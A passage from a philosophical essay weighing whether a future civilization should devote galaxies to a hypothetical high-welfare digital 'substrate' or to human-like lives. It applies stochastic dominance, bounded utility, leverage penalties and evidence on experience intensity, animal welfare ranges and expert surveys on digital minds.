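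A moral parliament stops extreme weights from dominating only when the disagreement is moral. Suppose all the delegates accept the same theory, which says that value adds up and that we should maximize its expectation, and they are unsure only whether the substrate has the rich experience that would give it a weight of 1,000,000. Each delegate then calculates an expected weight of 100, and they all vote to convert every galaxy.

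## How value beyond our reach changes the verdicts

Those delegates vote as they do because they all maximize expected value. Someone could share their moral theory but deny that rationality requires maximizing expected value. She would have considerable freedom in what to choose in both of our cases, but she may lose it once she counts the value in parts of the universe that we cannot affect.

### What rationality permits

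A permissivist, in Tarsney's terms, holds that rationality requires us neither to chase long shots nor to refuse them. *Exceeding Expectations* (Tarsney 2018) proposes a simple permissive rule, under which you may choose any option unless another available option stochastically dominates it.

Suppose for now that nothing beyond the civilization's reach has any value. In the one-in-ten-thousand case, human-like lives give the better chance of a total value of at least 1, and the substrate gives the better chance of a total value of at least 2. Neither option dominates, so the civilization may choose either one or any split between them. The same is true in the one-in-ten case.

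Tarsney has since defended a stricter position. He now thinks a person can rationally put a ceiling on value, or have no settled preference between a sure good and a long shot, but cannot rationally be a fanatic without limit, because someone could then use the St. Petersburg game to exploit her.

Gaps in preference also seem to leave a civilization open to exploitation. If it has no preference between the two uses, it might swap a universe of human-like lives for the substrate, and then swap the substrate for a universe of human-like lives with one galaxy missing. Tarsney answers that earlier choices constrain later ones, so a civilization that has given up the full universe must refuse anything the full universe dominates.

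### A ceiling on the whole universe

The ceiling formula v/(v + K) covered only the value that the civilization produces. Moorhouse and MacAskill think it is more natural to put the ceiling on the value of the whole universe. They expect the universe to contain a vast number of other civilizations, so ours can change the total only slightly. Any smooth curve is nearly straight over a small enough stretch, so a civilization with such a ceiling should in practice behave as if value were linear.

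The formula shows how this works. If b is the value that lies beyond our reach, the civilization now maximizes the expected value of

u = (v + b)/(v + b + K) = 1 − K/(v + b + K).

For a known, positive b, this ranks every option as the original formula would with K + b in place of K. We found that the substrate gets every galaxy in the one-in-ten-thousand case once K passes about 110,000, so a civilization with K = 1 converts everything if it knows that b is above 110,000. With a background of b = 10 billion, filling the reachable universe with human-like lives raises u by 1 part in 10²⁰, and filling it with the substrate raises u by about 100 parts in 10²⁰ on average. Without the background, the same civilization would give the substrate only 0.0018% of its galaxies.

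But converting everything is better only if the civilization is almost certain that the background exists. If it is alone, converting everything lowers its expected u from 0.5 to 0.01. If there are 10 billion units elsewhere, converting everything raises its expected u by only about 10⁻¹⁸. A credence of about 2 in a billion billion that it is alone is enough to make human-like lives the better choice. The curve is so flat when the universe is already full of value that a civilization with this ceiling should act as if it were alone unless it has overwhelming evidence otherwise. Moorhouse and MacAskill's argument is right if the background is known, but much weaker if the civilization is unsure that it exists.

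### A ceiling on the difference we make

A civilization can avoid the issue by applying the ceiling only to the difference it makes, as our earlier calculations effectively did. Moorhouse and MacAskill object that this view violates stochastic dominance.

Greaves and her colleagues raised the same objection to risk aversion about the difference one makes, and it also applies to a ceiling on that difference. Suppose two theories of mind are equally likely, and the value beyond our reach is 10 on the first and 12 on the second. One plan adds 1 on either theory, and another adds 4 on the first theory and nothing on the second. The second plan stochastically dominates the first, because it gives even chances of a total of 12 or 14, while the first gives even chances of 11 or 13. But with K = 1, the first plan's difference scores 0.5 and the second's averages 0.4, so someone who bounds the difference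 she makes will choose the first.

### How uncertainty about the rest creates dominance

A person who is unsure how much value lies elsewhere has less freedom than she seems to, even if she has no ceiling on value and no fixed attitude to risk. Tarsney compares doing nothing with a gamble that has an even chance of saving two lives and an even chance of costing one. Considered alone, neither option dominates the other. Now suppose she cares about the total number of lives and has only a vague idea of how many there are besides those at stake.

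Winning the gamble raises the total to a target it would otherwise miss if the rest of the world falls short by at most two lives. Losing it drops the total below a target it would otherwise reach if the rest of the world clears that target by less than one life. The first range is twice as wide as the second. If your credence is spread so smoothly that it never doubles or halves within a stretch of three lives, the gamble gives you a better chance of reaching every target, so it dominates doing nothing.

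This requires fairly heavy tails. Tarsney's condition is that credence falls no faster than exponentially as totals become more extreme. Under a normal distribution, which falls faster, the narrower window would hold more probability than the wider one if the target were terrible enough.

The same reasoning gives a rule of thumb for long shots. Let R be the interquartile range of the value elsewhere, the width of the band holding the middle half of your credence. For a target near the middle of that band, a sure gain of s has a probability of about s/(2R) of making the difference between missing and reaching it. A long shot with probability p of a prize much larger than R makes the difference whenever it succeeds and the value elsewhere falls short of the target, which has a probability of about p/2. So the long shot dominates roughly when p is greater than s/R.

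When the stakes are small compared with R, dominance requires almost the same choices as expected value. In one of Tarsney's examples, the agent is 95% sure of the background total to within 500 lives either way. An option has a 50% chance of losing one life and a probability p of saving two. It has higher expected value than doing nothing if p is above 0.25, and it dominates doing nothing if p is above about 0.2523. If the option could save 2,000 lives instead of two, the thresholds are 0.00025 and about 0.003, so dominance permits refusing it even when p is ten times the expected-value threshold.

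### How much background our cases need

In the one-in-ten-thousand case, choosing the substrate puts a sure 0.99 at risk, so R must be about 10,000. This means our uncertainty about the value elsewhere must span about 10,000 reachable universes full of human-like lives before converting everything dominates converting nothing. The exact calculation gives about 14,000 for the Laplace and Cauchy distributions, two standard heavy-tailed curves. In the one-in-ten case, R must be only about 10.

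Tarsney's cautious lower bound for R is a billion human lives, and he thinks the true figure is much larger. Uncertainty about how many people have lived on Earth, and how well, would alone give a range of about that size. At that lower bound, if a donor can save one life for certain, a long shot with a large enough prize dominates that option once its probability of success is above about one in a billion.

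It hardly matters to a civilization dividing up galaxies. The reachable universe has about 2 × 10²¹ stars. If only one star in a thousand supported ten billion people for a single generation, that would be 2 × 10²⁸ lives, and the one-in-ten-thousand case would need a range 10,000 times larger. Adding the unknown welfare of all the animals that have ever lived would fall far short. Only value beyond the Earth could make the substrate dominate.

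### One galaxy at a time

A civilization can also convert some of its galaxies, and dominance may rule out small shares long before it requires the civilization to convert everything. For a background with a Laplace distribution, which has exponential tails, the smallest share that no other share dominates is

x = R ln Q / [2 ln 2 × (W − 0.01)],

where Q is the expected gain from converting one more galaxy divided by the expected loss. Q is about 101 in the one-in-ten-thousand case and 112 in the one-in-ten case.

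| Range of value elsewhere, in reachable universes | Smallest permitted share, one-in-ten-thousand case | Smallest permitted share, one-in-ten case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0003% | 0.3% |
| 100 | 0.03% | 34% |
| 10,000 | 3.3% | 100% |
| 1 million | 100% | 100% |

The civilization may convert any share from the minimum up to 100%. With a range of one reachable universe, it must already convert about 67,000 galaxies in the one-in-ten-thousand case, but it may keep the other 20 billion or so for human-like lives.

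The civilization would reach a different answer if it judged each galaxy separately. Suppose R is still one reachable universe, but each galaxy has its own planner. Each planner chooses between one galaxy's worth of value for certain and a one-in-ten-thousand chance of a million galaxies' worth. Both amounts are tiny compared with 20 billion galaxies, so dominance agrees with expected value and each planner must convert. Together they convert everything, which the table does not require.

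Each planner mistakenly treats the other galaxies as unrelated background. If those galaxies hold the same substrate, they all succeed or fail together. Once 67,000 galaxies have been converted, converting another adds value mainly if the substrate is very valuable, in which case the universe is already several units better than it would otherwise be. In the far more likely case that the substrate is nearly worthless, converting another galaxy subtracts value. Dominance therefore no longer settles whether the conversion is an improvement.

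### When the rest depends on the same question

Tarsney's theorems assume that the value elsewhere is independent of which option we choose and of how well it turns out. That is reasonable when we are unsure whether a vaccine works, but doubtful when we are unsure whether very simple minds matter, because if they matter enormously here, they also matter enormously in every other galaxy that contains them.

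Suppose another civilization has already filled one reachable universe with the same substrate. If the substrate has its high weight, the total is already a million units higher than we would otherwise think, so our conversion helps only in a universe that is already wonderful. If the background is Laplace-distributed and otherwise independent, dominance requires us to convert nothing unless R is above about 300,000. Before, it required some conversion at any R.

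The universe-wide ceiling is even more sensitive. Suppose again that K = 1 and there is an immense amount of value elsewhere. In the one-in-ten-thousand case, every galaxy goes to the substrate if all the value elsewhere comes from human-like lives. But if others devote more than about nine parts in a million of the resources they use to the same substrate, every galaxy goes to human-like lives. In the one-in-ten case, the threshold is about 1%.

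The link could also run the other way. Perhaps simple minds are common elsewhere and mostly suffer, so a high weight would mean the universe is much worse than we thought. Conversion would then act like insurance, adding the most value when the total was lowest. Someone with a ceiling but no floor on value would convert everything in the one-in-ten-thousand case if the misery elsewhere were at least as great as the value our own galaxies could produce. To apply any of these results to the substrate, we need to know how many other civilizations there are and what they do with their galaxies.

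### Should distant events matter?

These results may make the whole approach look misguided, since it seems odd that the best use of our galaxies should depend on galaxies we will never see. Wilkinson's *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2020) turns this reaction into an argument for fanaticism. He holds that anyone who avoids fanaticism must let her ranking of options depend on remote events that her choice does not affect, including events in ancient Egypt.

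The principle at stake, as Francis sets it out, is Background Independence. If one gamble is at least as good as another, it must remain so when we add the same fixed outcome to both. The universe-wide ceiling violates this. As we saw, in the one-in-ten-thousand case a civilization with K = 1 converts a tiny share of its galaxies if it knows that nothing of value lies elsewhere, and all of them if it knows that enough does. It would need a census of unreachable galaxies before it could decide. (Ancient Egypt itself would make no practical difference, because its value is negligible at this scale.)

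But not every ceiling has this defect. Consider

u = 1 − exp(−v/c),

where c sets how quickly value approaches the ceiling. Adding a known amount b to every outcome multiplies every shortfall from the ceiling by exp(−b/c), so the ranking never changes. With c = 1, the substrate gets about 92,000 galaxies in the one-in-ten-thousand case, whatever lies elsewhere. The price is that bad outcomes count exponentially more as they get worse. If our credence in very bad totals falls too slowly, every option has an expected value of minus infinity and the formula can't rank any of them.

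Tarsney defends some sensitivity to distant events. He imagines Methuselah, the only sentient being who will ever exist, choosing between 100 happy years for certain and a 10% chance of 1,500. Either choice seems reasonable. Tarsney then adds a box that will later give Methuselah a random number of extra years, happy or unhappy, typically about 10,000. The gamble now gives him a better chance of reaching any given total, including 100 happy years, so the case for the safe choice disappears. For a utilitarian, Tarsney argues, it makes no difference whether the random years belong to Methuselah or to strangers in other galaxies.

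This is persuasive to someone who cares about a single total, but not to someone who thinks that each life matters separately, because Methuselah lives through all of his years while nobody lives through all the lives in the universe. Wilkinson's Indus Valley example also still applies, because a person who follows Tarsney's rule is again free to decline the long shot as soon as she learns exactly how much value there is elsewhere. A defender of the rule can reply that the case for the long shot rested on her uncertainty, so it should no longer hold once she is certain.

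*Egyptology and Fanaticism* (2023) defends the argument from distant events against objections from Russell and from Zachary Goodsell, and concludes that it remains compelling.

### What we know about the rest of the universe

Galaxies we can reach make up about 5% of those in the observable universe. Tarsney cites an analysis by Vardanyan and colleagues (2011), which found with 99% confidence that the whole universe is at least about 7.7 times as large as the observable part. That would make it at least 150 times as large as the part we can reach. If human-like lives filled all of it, a known background of that size would be large enough for the K = 1 ceiling to favor full conversion in the one-in-ten case, but hundreds of times too small in the one-in-ten-thousand case.

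Nobody knows of an upper bound on the size of the universe. In many models of cosmic inflation, the rapid expansion thought to have occurred just after the Big Bang, the observable universe is a smaller part of the whole than a grain of sand is of the Earth. Under Tarsney's starting assumption about the curvature of space, the probability that the universe exceeds a given volume falls only about 4.6-fold for each tenfold rise in that volume. Because this fall is less than tenfold, the expected size of the universe is infinite. The distribution also easily meets his condition on tails, provided average welfare might be either positive or negative. The universe may well be infinite, and philosophers do not agree on how to compare totals in that case.

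The amount of value beyond our reach depends on more than the size of the universe. Tarsney multiplies the number of galaxies by the number of stars per galaxy, populations of sentient beings per star, generations per population, individuals per generation and average welfare. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider other civilizations very likely in a universe this large, but don't estimate how common they are. Earth is the only planet we know to have life, and we can infer little from it about how often life begins, because we could not have found ourselves on a planet without life.

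Heavy tails are easier to establish than a wide range, because even a small credence in an enormous, crowded universe gives the distribution heavy tails but barely widens the middle half of our credence. This difference matters because of Tarsney's second theorem, which gives a condition that any dominating option must meet. In our cases, it implies that converting everything cannot dominate human-like lives if we have credence greater than p/(1 − p) that the value elsewhere lies within some band about one reachable universe wide.

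All the credence that we are effectively alone falls in one such band, because everything that has happened on Earth amounts to almost nothing on this scale. So the civilization keeps its freedom in the one-in-ten-thousand case if its credence that it is alone in the entire universe is at least 1 in 10,000, and in the one-in-ten case if that credence is above about 1 in 9. Many people who are confident that there is life elsewhere would hesitate to put the chance that they are wrong below 1 in 10,000.

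Better measurements of the cosmos are unlikely to settle this, because observations can't measure the curvature of space precisely enough to tell one very large universe from another, and a large universe could still be empty. Evidence about life would help more. If we found that life had started independently elsewhere in our solar system, it would be much harder to believe that nobody else exists in billions of galaxies. We would still need to know whether such life tends to produce civilizations that settle other galaxies, and whether those civilizations fill them with beings like us or with something closer to the substrate.

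## How much credence extreme weights deserve

Even if we learned what other civilizations build in their galaxies, we would still have to decide how likely the substrate is to have very high moral weight. Most alternatives to strict maximization treat a credence of one in ten very differently from one in ten thousand, so it matters which credence is reasonable. We chose both of these numbers for illustration.

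### Nine routes to a higher weight

Shulman and Bostrom list nine ways in which a digital mind could get more well-being from resources than a human does. They think the number of routes makes it more likely that at least one will work. The last column of the table shows whether each route raises value per unit of resource, which our cases depend on.

| Route | What it involves | Does it raise weight per unit of resource? |
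|---|---|---|
| Reproductive capacity | Minds can copy themselves as fast as hardware allows | No, because each copy needs its own resources |
| Cost of living | A digital mind may need much less energy than a human body and brain | Yes |
| Subjective speed | A mind may run thousands or millions of times faster than ours | Barely, because doubling the speed takes nearly twice the hardware |
| Hedonic skew | A mind spends more of its time in good states | Yes, up to the level of the best human states |
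| Hedonic range | A mind feels pleasures more intense than any human's | Yes, by an unknown factor |
| Inexpensive preferences | A mind wants only things that are easy to provide | Yes, if getting them is good for it |
| Preference strength | A mind wants things more strongly than any human does | Only if we can compare strength between minds |
| Objective goods | A mind has deeper friendships or greater achievements | Yes, if these goods make a life better |
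| Mind scale | Minds are much smaller or larger than ours | Yes, unless value rises exactly in proportion to size |

Human-like lives could also have some of these gains. People who ran on computers could live on few resources, and Shulman and Bostrom note that technology could improve the balance of pleasure and pain in humans, although altering a biological brain might take more resources and destroy features we value. The substrate's advantage over digital people has to come from how its minds differ from ours.

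The size of that advantage depends heavily on what makes a life go well. A mind whose only wish is for at least fourteen stars to exist would have everything it wants while using almost no resources. If every satisfied preference counts equally, its weight per unit of resource would be enormous. Some philosophers exclude unreasonable preferences, such as an obsession with counting blades of grass. Shulman and Bostrom reply that virtual reality could use few resources to satisfy close analogues of ordinary human wishes for love, knowledge and achievement.

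Preference strength is harder to use, because multiplying all of a mind's preferences by 1,000 does not change its choices. Methods that give every agent an equal say would rule out superhumanly strong preferences, but they might also give a thermostat as much say as a person.

### Pleasures as intense as the worst pains

Shulman and Bostrom's argument for a wider range of pleasure starts from evolution. An animal that stays in a fire can lose all its future offspring within moments, but no meal or sexual encounter can gain it as many so quickly. If the intensity of a feeling matches how strongly it moves us to act, natural selection would have favored making the worst pains more intense than the best pleasures. Engineers would not be bound by this pressure, so they could design minds whose pleasures are as intense as our worst torments.

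This argument supports a gain in the intensity of pleasure as large as the gap between our worst pains and our best pleasures. If a second of the worst pain is as bad as ten seconds of the best pleasure are good, pleasure could become ten times as intense. Someone who would refuse that second of pain even for a thousand seconds of pleasure should expect a much larger gain. The argument gives no reason to expect a gain larger than the gap, and Shulman and Bostrom say only that such bliss might be possible.

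They also consider the objection that felt intensity has a maximum. A feeling that takes up all of a mind's attention and overrides every other concern may be as intense as any feeling can be. They reply that a larger mind could be more conscious, and so contain a greater amount of this maximally intense feeling. That could give the larger mind a higher moral weight, but a larger mind also uses more resources. Its weight per unit of resources rises only if the amount of experience grows faster than the mind's size.

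### The best size for a mind

If a mind's well-being grows more slowly than the resources it needs as it gets larger, the best allocation is a vast number of tiny minds. If well-being grows faster, the best allocation is a few giant ones. Shulman and Bostrom argue that human-sized minds would be best only if there were a threshold or kink near our own size, which would be a suspicious coincidence unless we define well-being by reference to human experience. Our brains may not be ideal even for their size. Much of the cortex processes fine visual detail, yet blind people seem just as aware as sighted people.

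The argument makes it likely that some other size is better, but not that it is much better. Suppose a mind's well-being is proportional to its size raised to a power k. A mind s times the size of ours then has a weight per unit of resource of

s^(k − 1).

A mind a millionth of our size has a weight of about 4 per unit if k is 0.9, and 1,000 if k is 0.5. The weight reaches 1,000,000 only if k is 0, meaning the tiny mind matters as much as a person. For a mind a million times our size, a weight of 1,000 requires a k of 1.5.

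A single power is unlikely to hold across such a range, and very small systems may have no experience at all. Shulman and Bostrom point out that many theories of consciousness precise enough to apply to computers seem to count extremely simple systems as conscious. This could be taken as evidence that tiny minds matter or as evidence against the theories.

### How much human experiences vary

Moorhouse and MacAskill think the best experiences are far better than most others. As evidence, they cite a survey in which over half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy (2023), in *The heavy-tailed valence hypothesis*, report a pilot survey with the same design and result.

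A 2019 survey recruited people on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and paid them $1.75 each. Removing 13 responses that looked automated or unserious left 97 adults aged 21 to 64. Each person described their most intense pleasures and pains, rated them on a slider from 0 to 10, and then wrote how many times as intense the top experience was as the second. The median answer was 2 for both pleasure and pain. In the cleanest sample, of 77 people, a quarter of the answers were at least 3.5 for pleasure and at least 5 for pain.

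These ratios give a rough estimate of how heavy the tail is. If a person's experiences follow a power law with constant a, the probability that the most intense is at least r times as intense as the second is r^−a, however many experiences the person has had. A median ratio of 2 means that 2^−a = 1/2, so a = 1, the largest value of a for which the average intensity is infinite. With a = 1, a quarter of people would give a ratio of at least 4, which is close to the survey result.

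But a small change in the answers would change the conclusion. The median scores for the two worst pains were 9.6 and 8.0 on the slider, a ratio of 1.2. If that were the true median ratio, a would be about 3.8 and the top 1% of experiences would supply only about 3% of the average. More than 85% of respondents described a larger ratio in words than their slider scores implied. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy suggest that people run out of room near the top of the scale and score their most extreme experiences too close together. The gap could also arise because people exaggerate when asked for a multiple, or find the question confusing. Twelve of the 77 people in the cleanest pain sample scored their second most intense pain above their most intense.

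Some people who compare pains professionally also describe a wide range of intensity. On Schmidt's index of insect stings, which he based on his own experience, ten honeybee stings are equivalent to one harvester ant sting, and ten harvester ant stings to one bullet ant sting. *Logarithmic Scales of Pleasure and Pain* (Gómez-Emilsson, 2019) argues that ordinary rating scales compress a long tail of intense experiences.

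An evolutionary argument against extreme weights is that, if more intense feelings use more energy, evolution should have made feelings only intense enough to get us to act. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy reply that the brain may need spare capacity for rare occasions when many causes of pleasure or pain coincide.

How we measure intensity matters too. In one proposed thought experiment, we raise a pain until the person just notices the difference, count that as one step, and repeat until the person can't notice any further increase. Suppose each step is a 1% increase and there are 1,000 steps. The final pain is 1,000 times as intense as the first noticeable one if we count steps, and about 21,000 times as intense if we compound the increases. The experiment doesn't show which number should determine moral weight.

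The survey shows at most that human experiences could differ in intensity by a factor of a hundred or more. That would make a weight of 1,000 easier to believe, because a mind could stay at an intensity that humans reach only briefly. A weight of 1,000,000 would probably require states that no human brain can reach, and the survey offers no evidence about those.

### Welfare ranges in animals

The Rethink Priorities project that Shiller worked on is the most systematic attempt to estimate moral weights, and covers 11 farmed species, including pigs, chickens, shrimp and silkworms. It estimates each species' welfare range, which is the difference between the best and worst states an animal can experience, relative to that of humans. The researchers reviewed the evidence on more than 90 traits, used the relevant ones as proxies for the capacity for welfare, and ran simulations that varied the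 model and the traits each species was assumed to have.

Several features of this method keep its estimates moderate. It scores animals by traits that matter in humans, which leaves little room for a score far above ours, although it doesn't cap an animal's range at the human one. A substrate without memory or plans would lack many of those traits, so it would score low even if its bliss were intense. The project also assumes that an animal's pleasures can be as intense as its pains, which Shulman and Bostrom's evolutionary argument gives reason to doubt.

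The choice of summary statistic also matters, because a median does not depend on how large the tail values are, and these can make the expected weight many times larger than the median. According to *Welfare Range and Probability of Sentience Distributions*, the project replaced its initial estimates with the medians of its simulated distributions.

The project assumes hedonism, but Rethink Priorities' *Theories of Welfare and Welfare Range Estimates* argues that using another theory of well-being would probably change the estimated differences between species by less than a factor of ten. The argument relies on the claim that pleasure and pain make up much of welfare on any plausible theory. That claim is reasonable for pigs, but less reasonable for a mind designed to have only pleasure and pain.

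Modest estimates for individual animals can still imply high weights per unit of resource. A honeybee has about a million neurons and a human about 86 billion. If a bee's welfare range were a hundredth of ours, it would be about 860 times as large as ours per neuron. Someone who accepts this about bees should not be surprised if an engineered mind had a weight of 1,000, and finding such a weight absurd is a reason to doubt that bees feel that much.

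### What experts expect from digital minds

Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 people for *Futures with Digital Minds* in February and March 2025, including specialists in digital minds, AI researchers, philosophers and forecasters. They defined a digital mind as a computer system capable of subjective experience, and asked respondents to consider only digital minds whose capacity for welfare is at least roughly that of a human.

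The median respondent gave a 90% probability that digital minds are possible in principle and a 73% probability that someone will eventually create one. The median probability of a digital mind existing was 20% by 2030, 50% by 2050 and 65% by 2100.

Respondents were also told to suppose that the first digital mind is a machine-learning system created by 2040. The median estimates were that digital minds would together match the welfare capacity of 1,000 humans within one year, a million within two, a billion within five and a trillion within ten. Some respondents expected this to take centuries.

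Most of this growth would come from making more minds, which doesn't raise weight per unit of resource. The survey question closest to ours was how much of digital welfare, ten years after the first digital mind, would belong to minds with more than 1,000 times a human's capacity. The most common answer was 0%, the median 7.5% and the mean 23%. Skeptics doubted that anyone could build such minds so soon, that there would be a commercial reason to, or that welfare rises in proportion to computing power. Others saw no reason for welfare to level off near the human range.

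Even these answers don't give us a credence for our cases. A mind with 1,000 times a human's capacity might need 1,000 times the resources, and a low share after ten years is compatible with a high chance that a mature civilization could build such minds.

Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably overrepresents people who think digital minds are plausible or important. They point to a larger survey by Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, in which the median respondent among both AI researchers and the US public thought AI with subjective experience was 50% likely by 2050. That supports the forecast of when digital minds will arrive, but not of how much welfare they will have.

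One respondent was cautious because of a "sci-fi penalty", the idea that we should give a scenario less credence if it sounds crazy. In *Why digital minds could be a big deal*, Saad agrees that dismissing what sounds like science fiction usually works. But he argues that it is a poor guide to the distant future, because our ancestors could not have used it to tell which imagined technologies would become real. He thinks there is about a 70% chance that an AI system could matter morally for its own sake.

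Doubts about whether computers can have experiences therefore make only a modest difference. If there is a 70% chance that they can, a 10% credence in a weight of 1,000 requires a credence of about 14% in that weight, assuming they can. Nearly all the difference between our cases must come from how much those experiences could be worth.

### Limits on computation

Physics limits how much computation a unit of energy can support. Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that erasing one bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. The human brain uses about 20 watts, and one estimate in the expert survey is that it performs 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations per second. At that rate, each operation uses about 7 million times the minimum energy for erasing one bit.

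If an operation must erase 1,000 bits, a perfectly efficient computer at room temperature could run about 7,000 brains' worth of computation on one brain's energy. The minimum energy needed to erase a bit falls in proportion to temperature, so a computer near the temperature of deep space could run about 100 times more. Computers that avoid erasing information could in principle do even better. Physics therefore doesn't rule out a weight of 1,000,000 from more energy-efficient computation.

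But digital people could use the same computers. Saad's post cites calculations by Toby Newberry that the Milky Way could support 10³⁶ biological people or 10⁴⁵ digital ones, assuming that the digital people use 1% of the stars' light and are as energy-efficient as a human brain. Moving human-like minds onto computers would yield a billion times as many lives from the same galaxy, without stripping the minds down to bliss. If our unit is a galaxy of digital people, this gain does not count in the substrate's favor.

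Landauer's limit applies to operations, and no law of physics gives how much pleasure or moral value an operation can produce. To turn a limit on computation into a limit on value, we need a further premise, such as the premise that valuable experience is proportional to the computation that produces it. Suppose a fraction f of the operations in a human-like mind contributes to valuable experience. A mind that used all its operations this way would have a weight of 1/f relative to a digital person. A weight of 1,000 then requires that only one in a thousand of our operations contributes to valuable experience, and a weight of 1,000,000 requires one in a million.

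Someone who accepts the premise can reasonably doubt that our brains are so wasteful. Rejecting it leaves open the possibility that a small change in design could make the same computation far more valuable, in which case physics sets no upper limit on its value.

### A penalty for leverage

The evidence so far leaves room for large weights, but a skeptic may say that we should have been much more doubtful of them from the start. On this view, credence in a claim should fall at least as fast as the claimed stakes rise, so a claim of a thousand times as much value should start with at most a thousandth of the probability.

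The economist Robin Hanson suggested a reason for this in response to Pascal's mugging. Suppose the mugger says that your choice will determine the fate of N people. If one person controls the fate of N others, only about one person in N can be in that position, so the prior probability that you are that person is about 1/N. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who gave Pascal's mugging its name, calls this a leverage penalty. Because the probability falls in proportion to N, naming a larger number does not raise the expected number of people affected.

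The argument depends on counting people, so it applies to moral weights only in part. Suppose the substrate would have a weight of N because it holds N times as many minds as the same resources would support as human-like lives. If p is our credence in this before the penalty, the penalty reduces it to p/N, and its contribution to the expected weight is

(p/N) × N = p.

Because p is at most 1, this contribution can't exceed the value of human-like lives. If p is 1/10 and N is 1,000, the contribution is 0.1, so every galaxy goes to human-like lives.

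If the substrate instead has a high weight because its experiences are more intense or its minds have higher moral status, there are no extra people we could have been, so there is no penalty and the expected weight stays at about 100. Our leverage over the 20 billion galaxies also makes no difference, because we have it whichever use we choose.

One problem, which Yudkowsky himself raised, is that if N is large enough, no evidence a human could collect would overcome the penalty. You would have to go on doubting the mugger even after he tore open the sky in front of you. The penalty could also lead us to reject beliefs that seem well supported. Newberry estimates that the reachable universe could support 10⁵⁴ digital people. A prior of one in 10⁵⁴ that our civilization could affect that many people would outweigh all our evidence from astronomy.

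### Shrinking an estimate toward a prior

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in 2011 that we shouldn't take estimates of expected value literally, even when they are unbiased. He argued that we should treat an estimate as one piece of evidence and combine it with what we believed before. If both the prior and the error in the estimate follow a bell curve, the best combined estimate is an average of the prior mean and the new estimate, each weighted in inverse proportion to its variance. A rougher estimate therefore shrinks more toward the prior.

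Suppose our prior for the substrate's weight is lognormal, with a median of 0.01 and a standard deviation of one factor of ten. Its expected weight is 0.14, so we would give every galaxy to human-like lives. Then someone argues that the weight is 1,000,000, eight factors of ten above our median. If the argument's typical error is two factors of ten, its variance is four times the prior's, so the estimate counts for a fifth of the average. Our median moves a fifth of the way to the estimate, or 1.6 factors of ten, from 0.01 to 0.4.

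| Typical error in the argument | New median weight | New expected weight | Every galaxy goes to |
|---|---|---|---|
| One factor of ten | 100 | 380 | the substrate |
| Two factors of ten | 0.4 | 3.3 | the substrate |
| Three factors of ten | 0.06 | 0.7 | human-like lives |

In the second row, shrinkage removes nearly all of the claimed weight of a million, but the substrate still gets every galaxy because the remaining uncertainty raises its average weight.

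Bell curves on an ordinary scale, which Karnofsky used, shrink the claim much more. If the prior has a mean of 0.01 and a standard deviation of 1, and the estimate of 1,000,000 has a typical error of 1,000,000, the new expected weight is 0.010001. A claim of a billion with an error of a billion would raise it even less, so on this model a larger claim is less persuasive.

But the conclusion depends almost entirely on the prior. A bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 gives a weight of 10 a probability below one in 10²² before anyone has made an argument. For charities, a long record of programs that did less good than people had hoped can justify a narrow prior. We have no such record for engineered minds. The animal estimates are perhaps the closest thing, and they cover only minds that evolution produced.

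### The winner among many estimates

James Smith and Robert Winkler described a related problem, the optimizer's curse, in 2006. If you estimate the value of many options and choose the one with the highest estimate, you should expect it to be worth less than you estimated, because options often rank highest when their value has been overestimated.

Suppose engineers assess 100 substrates that all have a true weight of 1, and their errors have a standard deviation of a factor of ten. The highest estimate will typically be about 300. With 10,000 substrates, it will be about 6,500. Searching through more designs therefore raises the highest estimate even when no design is better than any other.

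This applies to moral weights more fully than the leverage penalty does. The substrate is by definition the result of a search for the most valuable arrangement of matter, and we could also search among moral theories for one that gives some arrangement an enormous weight. A business that overestimates a project finds out when the profits come in, but we would have no similar way to learn that a galaxy of substrate was worthless.

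The optimizer's curse affects raw estimates, and shrinking them toward a sound prior removes it. If a one-in-ten-thousand credence already takes into account how we came to consider the substrate, reducing it again would count the same doubt twice. But the credence would be suspect if it came from taking the most exciting argument at face value.

### How much confidence the skeptic needs

These arguments give reasons to start from low credences, but the skeptic needs credence to keep falling quickly at every level. To pass the tenfold test by a safe margin, someone who learned that the substrate's weight was at least 1,000 would have to think there was less than a one-in-ten chance that it was at least 10,000, and be as doubtful about each further factor of ten. Many people who made that first discovery would become less sure of their other assumptions about minds, and so less confident that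 the weight stopped there.

A skeptic who assigns a probability below one in a billion to weights above a billion is claiming to be almost certain about a question on which she has little evidence. If she made a billion independent judgments with that confidence, she should expect to be wrong about once.

Probabilities must add up to 1, so credence in larger and larger weights has to fall eventually, but it could fall slowly. For example, someone could consistently give a probability of 1/k to weights of at least 10^k, for every positive whole number k. That would put a probability of one in six on weights of at least a million.

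We are often extremely confident that specific, arbitrary claims are false. Few people would think it overconfident to give a lottery ticket a one-in-100-million chance of winning. A tiny credence in a moral weight of 10¹⁵ is similarly reasonable if someone has only named the number, without explaining how a mind could have that much weight.

A weight of 1,000 relative to digital people could come from pleasures ten times as intense as ours, without extra computation, in a mind that needs only a hundredth of our operations. Neither claim is outlandish, although both could easily be false. A weight of 1,000,000 could come from pleasures 100 times as intense in a mind that needs a ten-thousandth of the operations. Neither the surveys nor the study of animals can support claims that extreme, but we can still describe the possibility. A credence of one in ten in the first weight seems high but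 defensible for someone who already finds tiny minds plausible. Any particular credence in the second, including one in ten thousand, is harder to justify.

### Findings that would help

It would be most useful to learn how much of a brain's activity contributes to pleasure. If valuable experience is proportional to computation and a tenth of our brains' operations contribute to it, no design could have more than ten times the weight of a digital person. That would rule out both of our high weights. If only one operation in 100,000 contributed, the limit would be 100,000, and a weight of 1,000 would look modest.

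Clear evidence that bees feel pain would make it harder to believe that experience needs a brain of roughly our size. The credence in minds a millionth of our size should fall sharply if experience turned out to need large networks of interacting parts.

Better surveys could narrow the estimates of how much human experiences differ. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy recommend larger samples, a random order of questions and checks for people who tend to exaggerate. Researchers could also ask how many ordinary days people would give up for one of their best. Pain ratings are hard to compare because one patient's 7 out of 10 may be much worse than another's. The Association for Psychological Science's *Measuring Pain With a Flash* describes how Linda Bartoshuk and her colleagues have used magnitude matching to get around this problem. The method compares a pain with a different kind of sensation, such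 as the brightness of a light. If careful work brought the median ratio down from 2 to 1.2, the case for a heavy tail in human experience would largely disappear.

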